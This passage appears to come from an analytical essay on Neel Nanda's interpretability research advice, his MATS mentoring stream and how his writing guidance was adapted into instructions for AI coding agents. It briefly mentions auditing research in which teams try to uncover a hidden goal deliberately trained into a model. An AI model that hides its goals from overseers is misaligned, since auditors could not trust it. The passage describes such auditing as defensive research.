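Carlini is stricter and wants exactly one idea per paper. Nanda's paper on modular addition would probably not meet that standard. He and his colleagues claimed to have worked out the algorithm a small network used. They also studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. They argued that the algorithm develops gradually, well before the sudden improvement. Nanda says this was more like two papers, though they shared a theme. Keeping them together made sense, since the team could track the algorithm's development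 only because they knew what to look for.

The strength of a claim should match the evidence. For the earlier hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn token, one real example is enough to show that this can happen. To claim that it generally happens, a researcher would need results from many prompts and models. With less, they can call the evidence suggestive or limit the claim to the cases they tested. Nanda also lists guarantees that something is always true, but only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

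Nanda recommends starting with a very short version of the paper and expanding it. The researcher first explains the project aloud to someone, then lists the claims with one to three key experiments for each. They then outline the introduction in bullet points, outline the whole paper, and draft the figures before writing full prose and editing it repeatedly. Nanda suggests getting feedback at each stage, because he finds it much easier to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense text.

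He also suggests spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. His half-joking reason is that each gets about the same total attention, measured as the number of readers times how long they read. If 1,000 people spend a minute on the abstract and 50 people spend 20 minutes on the main text, both get 1,000 minutes. This split makes sense for polishing but not for checking, since the few people who read the methods are the most likely to build on them. Nanda treats checking as a separate step before writing, when he wants researchers to verify every experiment worth mentioning if they can, and at least 75% of them.

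### What counts as evidence

If a new method makes three changes to standard practice, comparing the full method with the standard one won't show which changes helped. Nanda therefore recommends ablations, in which researchers remove one change at a time and measure the effect. But if two of the changes do the same job, removing either one may make little difference, even though the method needs one of them.

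Nanda's earlier warning about flattering examples applies to papers too, so he asks researchers to disclose how they chose their examples and, ideally, to include some random ones. He also wants them to track which results came before they formed a hypothesis and which came after, since explaining a result is easier than predicting it.

Nanda also warns against the usual statistical threshold of p < 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Someone who tests 100 false hypotheses will get, on average, five results below 0.05 but only 0.1 below 0.001. In exploratory work, where the number of possible hypotheses is huge, Nanda recommends being sceptical of any result with p above 0.001.

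In support, he quotes a summary of replication attempts in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The summary cites Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Predicting replicability*, pooled 103 findings from four replication projects and reports that 51 replicated, and that the original p-values were significantly related to the outcome. The summary describes the findings as psychology, but 39 of them came from experimental economics and other social science. The figures support Nanda's general point that weaker p-values deserve less trust, but they don't test the 0.001 threshold. None of them come from machine learning, where he says such tests are fairly rare.

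Even a successful prediction can mislead. Nanda's example is his work on a "toy model of universality" (universality is the idea that different networks learn similar solutions to the same problem). Before the team had its key evidence, he worked out an algorithm that he thought the network would use, based on representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes symmetries with matrices. The predictions came true and he felt very confident, but follow-up work found that the network used a different algorithm, which also involved representation theory.

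Bayes' rule, written as odds, shows how this can happen:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(result if A) / P(result if B).

If both algorithms predict the same result with equal confidence, the fraction is 1 and their relative odds don't change, however precise the prediction was. Writing the prediction down in advance prevents a researcher from inventing an explanation afterwards, but it can't rule out an alternative they never considered. Nanda advises thinking hard about what might be missing and asking other people, but accepts that researchers eventually have to move on. He also recommends using several different kinds of evidence, which gives an unknown alternative more chances to predict the wrong result.

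### Narrative and overclaiming

Nanda acknowledges that looking for a great narrative tempts researchers to ignore results that contradict it. His suggestion for finding the narrative, which is to ask what results would be most exciting to show someone, adds to the temptation. Exciting results are often surprising, and he says he expects a bold claim to be false until he has seen good evidence for it. Researchers who choose their most exciting results should therefore expect more of them to be wrong.

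Nanda's main safeguard is red-teaming. He also advises researchers to reproduce key experiments from scratch or by a different method, work hard to make the baselines strong, and describe the limitations openly. He suggests using the end of the abstract to make the standard of evidence clear, for instance by calling the work a preliminary step. Carlini advises leaving hedges out of the abstract and giving a clean but true version of the result. That works for a well-established finding, but omitting the hedge from a tentative one would misrepresent it.

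Career incentives make restraint harder. Nanda thinks a paper at a top conference could help a newcomer's career, and that reviewers favour work that seems new and exciting. He tells his mentees to do the best science they can for most of the project, then package it for the conference at the end. If the packaging makes the paper worse, they can undo those changes before posting their own version online.

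Most of these safeguards depend on the researcher's own honesty and scepticism, and Nanda warned earlier that people can't feel when they lack scepticism. The stronger ones involve other people. He recommends showing claims to experienced researchers, swapping drafts with someone else writing a paper, and publishing code that runs on a fresh machine so others can check the results. He admits in a footnote that he doesn't always follow his own writing advice.

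## Training and reception, from mid-2025 to the end of 2026

In August 2025, three months after the last essay appeared, Nanda advertised places in the next round of his MATS stream. Applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they had learned. He expected to take about 32 of them into a paid five-week online exploration phase, and then about 8 of those into 12 weeks of supervised research in Berkeley.

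### The MATS stream

For the first three weeks of the exploration phase, participants would work part-time and choose how to prepare, whether by reading, attending talks or trying projects of a few days with one another. They would then spend two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda would choose people for the research phase largely based on the results. In that phase, each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. That comes to 18 hours over the 12 weeks, so even the scholars he chose would have to make most of their decisions without him.

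Much of this matches the essays. Nanda's ideal application had a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear write-up, which roughly correspond to the essays' understanding and distillation stages. He told applicants not to rush the writing and allowed up to two extra hours for a summary. The unstructured weeks gave participants practice at working without a set plan, which he thinks junior researchers find hard. He described his main role as lending scholars his research taste while they developed their own.

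The resemblance doesn't show that the essays shaped the stream. The previous round also had an exploration phase, and its research phase had already begun when he posted the advertisement. The essays and the stream draw on the same years of mentoring.

The format continued into 2026. Ha (2025) of MATS announced in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* that about 32 people would take part online from 2 February to 6 March and about 8 in person from 1 June to 21 August. MATS set an application deadline of 6 September 2026 for its Winter 2027 round, which runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and includes a stream led by Nanda.

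Nanda listed good taste among what he looks for in applicants, but admitted his assessments were "super noisy". MATS tried to measure taste directly in its summer 2026 round. Many empirical research streams tested applicants by having them evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 applicants' scores with whether a mentor later ranked them for a possible place. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS's main score, which combines research, technical and soft skills, did about as well, at 62%.

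Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. But the averages were close, at 54.2 for ranked applicants and 50.4 for the others, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. The taste score had almost no correlation with the main score, so the two seem to measure different things, and MATS expects them to work better together. The gain would probably be small, since using both would raise the 63% to about 68% if the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

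The test was also easy to game. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top category's. Mentors ranked only three of them, which MATS attributes to the evidence of misuse. That suggests the mentors could see at least some of the test results. If so, the results may have influenced the rankings they were supposed to predict. The rankings are also only mentors' opinions of applicants who have not yet started the project.

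### A curriculum for beginners

Nanda wrote most of his September 2025 beginners' guide for readers without a mentor, and in it he turns his four research stages into a curriculum. Beginners first spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on basics such as linear algebra, coding a small language model from scratch, and using probes and activation patching. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and after that work in sprints of one or two weeks.

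Nanda orders the skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback on writing experiment code or interpreting a single result comes within minutes or hours. It takes days for exploring without getting stuck, weeks for choosing the next experiment and knowing when to abandon a direction, and months for coming up with good ideas. Beginners therefore start in the middle of the research process, with exploration and understanding, and leave ideation and distillation for later.

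Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" at first by borrowing a problem. He suggests replicating a paper that traced chat models' refusals to a single direction in the activations, then extending it. Trying the method on another model is easy because the same data will do, but trying it on a concept other than refusal is harder. To practice exploration, he suggests using as many techniques as possible to find the secret word that a model has been trained to conceal. He also advises spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

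This order partly answers a question from a reader of Nanda's second essay, who had learned the stages in reverse and asked whether the earlier ones take longer to get good at. Nanda agrees that ideation does, but he is less optimistic about distillation. He thinks researchers can soon learn to write up results but need much longer to learn to make them clear to others.

The guide also gives stopping rules, which the first two essays lacked. In a short project, someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. In a longer project, five hours without learning anything new is a reason to change approach, and two days is a reason to seriously consider changing project. At the end of each sprint, the default is to move on unless the project seems truly promising.

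Nanda gives no data to support these time limits, which only make sense where experiments are quick. A five-hour limit is useless if one training run takes a day. The limits also rely on beginners to judge whether they have learned something. They will help people who are stuck, but someone with a bug in their code may feel that they are learning something new every hour and not realize that their results are wrong.

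The rule for sprints is easier to defend. Suppose one project in five is worth continuing, and that a sprint looks promising for 70% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. (These figures are invented.) Among the projects that look unpromising, the share that are good is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.70 ≈ 9%.

Moving on is then usually right, although the researcher will abandon 30% of their good projects. That may be acceptable for a beginner whose main aim is to learn. Someone with a rare idea that takes months to show results would have more reason to ignore the rule.

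The guide also covers some of what the missing essay on ideation would have covered. Nanda asks readers to spend at least an hour writing down at least 20 ideas, putting quantity before quality. He advises anyone with a mentor to rate the ideas out of ten in private, then see the mentor's ratings and discuss the largest differences. For the best few, he suggests they ask what success would look like, what skills and computing power the project needs, and how surprised they would be to find nothing interesting after a month. People without a mentor can still shorten the list by gut feeling, but they won't learn from this whether their gut feeling is any good.

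Nanda also changed the second essay's term "moving fast" to "productivity", because he thought the original phrase may have confused people. He now stressed long-term output and said he did not mean burning out or cutting corners.

### Choosing problems after December 2025

In the same guide, Nanda warned newcomers about fads. He no longer recommended studying toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, as he himself had studied modular addition. He also thought researchers had written too many papers on small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including some of his own. Three months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind set out a different way of choosing problems and testing progress.

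In the essays, a north star was usually the goal of one stage, such as gaining information. The team now used the term for a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and wanted each project to have one. They paired it with a proxy task, a concrete test that tracks progress towards the goal and makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Examples include predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and working out a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately given a model.

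By this standard, a researcher asking what changes during chat fine-tuning, a question from Nanda's first essay, would now also need to say what someone could do with the answer and how to check that they can do it.

The team still supports exploratory projects, which start from curiosity, alongside focused ones, which start from a proxy task. They recommend exploring for a limited time in a setting likely to be useful, then using a proxy task to check whether the findings hold up. They also advise trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. This extends Nanda's earlier advice about baselines by making the baseline the project's starting point.

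His MATS stream changed in the same direction. According to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page for the early 2027 stream, scholars can study a model's internals or use methods that don't examine them, whichever suits the problem.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this puts interpretability at a disadvantage, because researchers who study internals take on extra work and are then judged against methods that avoid it. The research that survives will be the work that beat the baseline, which may not be the work that produced the most understanding. Nanda's guide describes a competition that shows how close such comparisons can be. Several teams tried to find a model's hidden goal. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team without access to the internals came second.

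One competition is limited evidence. If a simple method works as well as studying a model's internals, a researcher has learned only that this task didn't require studying them. That is much more useful to someone who wants to audit models than to someone who wants to know how they work, so the objection is strongest for people who don't share the team's practical goals.

Another critic, on LessWrong, thought that reasoning about impact steers people away from major discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. They asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, since a field may need a few people who ignore impact even if most do better by considering it. Nanda's essays give beginners limited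 help in deciding which kind of researcher to be.

### The stream's record

In the August 2025 advertisement, Nanda said that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five of the eight scholars in the round then under way had started with minimal interpretability experience. On its Winter 2027 page, MATS says he has worked with about 60 people.

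This is good evidence that people who join the stream tend to do well. It is much weaker evidence for the advice in the essays, which had existed for only about four of those 36 months. Scholars presumably heard much of the same advice from Nanda in person before he published it, so the older results are still relevant. But they also got a stipend, a research partner, help with choosing a problem, and a mentor who could vouch for them to employers, so nobody can tell from the totals how much the advice contributed.

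Selection makes the totals even harder to interpret. Nanda picks the final eight after watching them do research for two weeks, and people who do well in a sprint would probably have produced good work elsewhere. Those who narrowly missed a place are an imperfect comparison group, because in one round Nanda helped eight to ten people who went no further than the exploration phase write papers, and five people, possibly including some of the same ones, found other mentors through that phase.

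Conference papers are also an imperfect measure of good research. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in which a second committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen for special attention. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

Nanda wrote in September 2025 that his scholars of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed a good chunk of the difference to better AI tools for coding. Both groups came before the essays. The tools have kept improving, which also complicates comparisons between later scholars and earlier ones.

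Nanda also reported that the median participant in the exploration phase rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This figure usefully includes people who didn't reach the research phase. But participants had chosen to spend the five weeks this way and had to imagine the alternative. They were also rating the whole experience, including the people they met.

MATS has had trouble measuring results across its whole programme. According to the MATS website, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, but MATS also selected them for their interest and ability. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* examines the scores that fellows receive for their research plans. The scores correlated only modestly with later publications, and MATS concluded that mentors' evaluations were a cleaner measure of how a fellow had done, though the mentors had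 also trained the fellows.

### Readers and AI agents

The essays had a friendly but modest reception. In February 2026 Nanda's four posts had scores of 23, 20, 14 (the essay on taste) and 29 (the essay on writing papers) on the Alignment Forum, where members vote posts up or down. Copies of the first two on the Effective Altruism Forum scored 45 and 36. Readers' comments were mostly short and approving, and the more substantial criticism was of the December change of direction.

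One reader of Nanda's first essay, who had written a thesis on US-Soviet relations, contrasted it with research in the humanities. The reader's thesis adviser kept a note on his monitor that read "What is the argument?" Nanda would want researchers to ask that during distillation, but he wants them to tolerate not having an argument during exploration. A historian may also spend months in an archive before finding an argument, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. The larger difference is in feedback, since a historian can't test a hypothesis with a quick experiment.

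Another commenter had put the essay's principles into the standing instructions for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and planned to use them in their organisation's automated safety researcher. They had developed the instructions by getting the agent to run a variation on a published experiment from only a short request. With the new instructions, the agent could finish the task and took fewer steps than before.

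The commenter said they had not tested the instructions systematically and did not really know how helpful they were. They had also tuned the instructions on the same task they used to judge them. They began when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was new, about two months before the essay came out, so the improvement may have little to do with Nanda.

Nanda's advice on writing has spread further. On 11 January 2026 the GitHub user max-andr posted *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, based on public advice from Nanda, Perez, Steinhardt and the machine learning researcher Jakob Foerster. The guide is a CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. MacLullich (2026) copied the file about two hours later.

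The file begins with Nanda's idea of a narrative built on one to three specific claims, and includes his advice on red-teaming, baselines and p-values. But because it combines several people's advice, it contains at least one conflict. max-andr tells the agent to match its confidence to the evidence, with hedged claims as one option, but later tells it to almost always drop hedging words. A person would probably notice the conflict and use their judgement, but an agent might follow whichever instruction it weighted more heavily and make a tentative result sound certain.

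Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing* is a set of instructions installed by default with an AI agent called Hermes. It credits Nanda with the idea of the narrative and repeats his suggestion for dividing up the writing time. It also has a rule that the agent should not run an experiment unless it supports a claim in the paper, which Nanda would be unlikely to accept for a whole project.

That rule is reasonable once a researcher has findings to write up, and Orchestra Research has the agent look through existing results first and record failed attempts. But the rule would prohibit most exploration for an agent starting with only a question. Nanda, for example, had no claim to support when he found the neuron that led to the answer in the Othello-GPT project.
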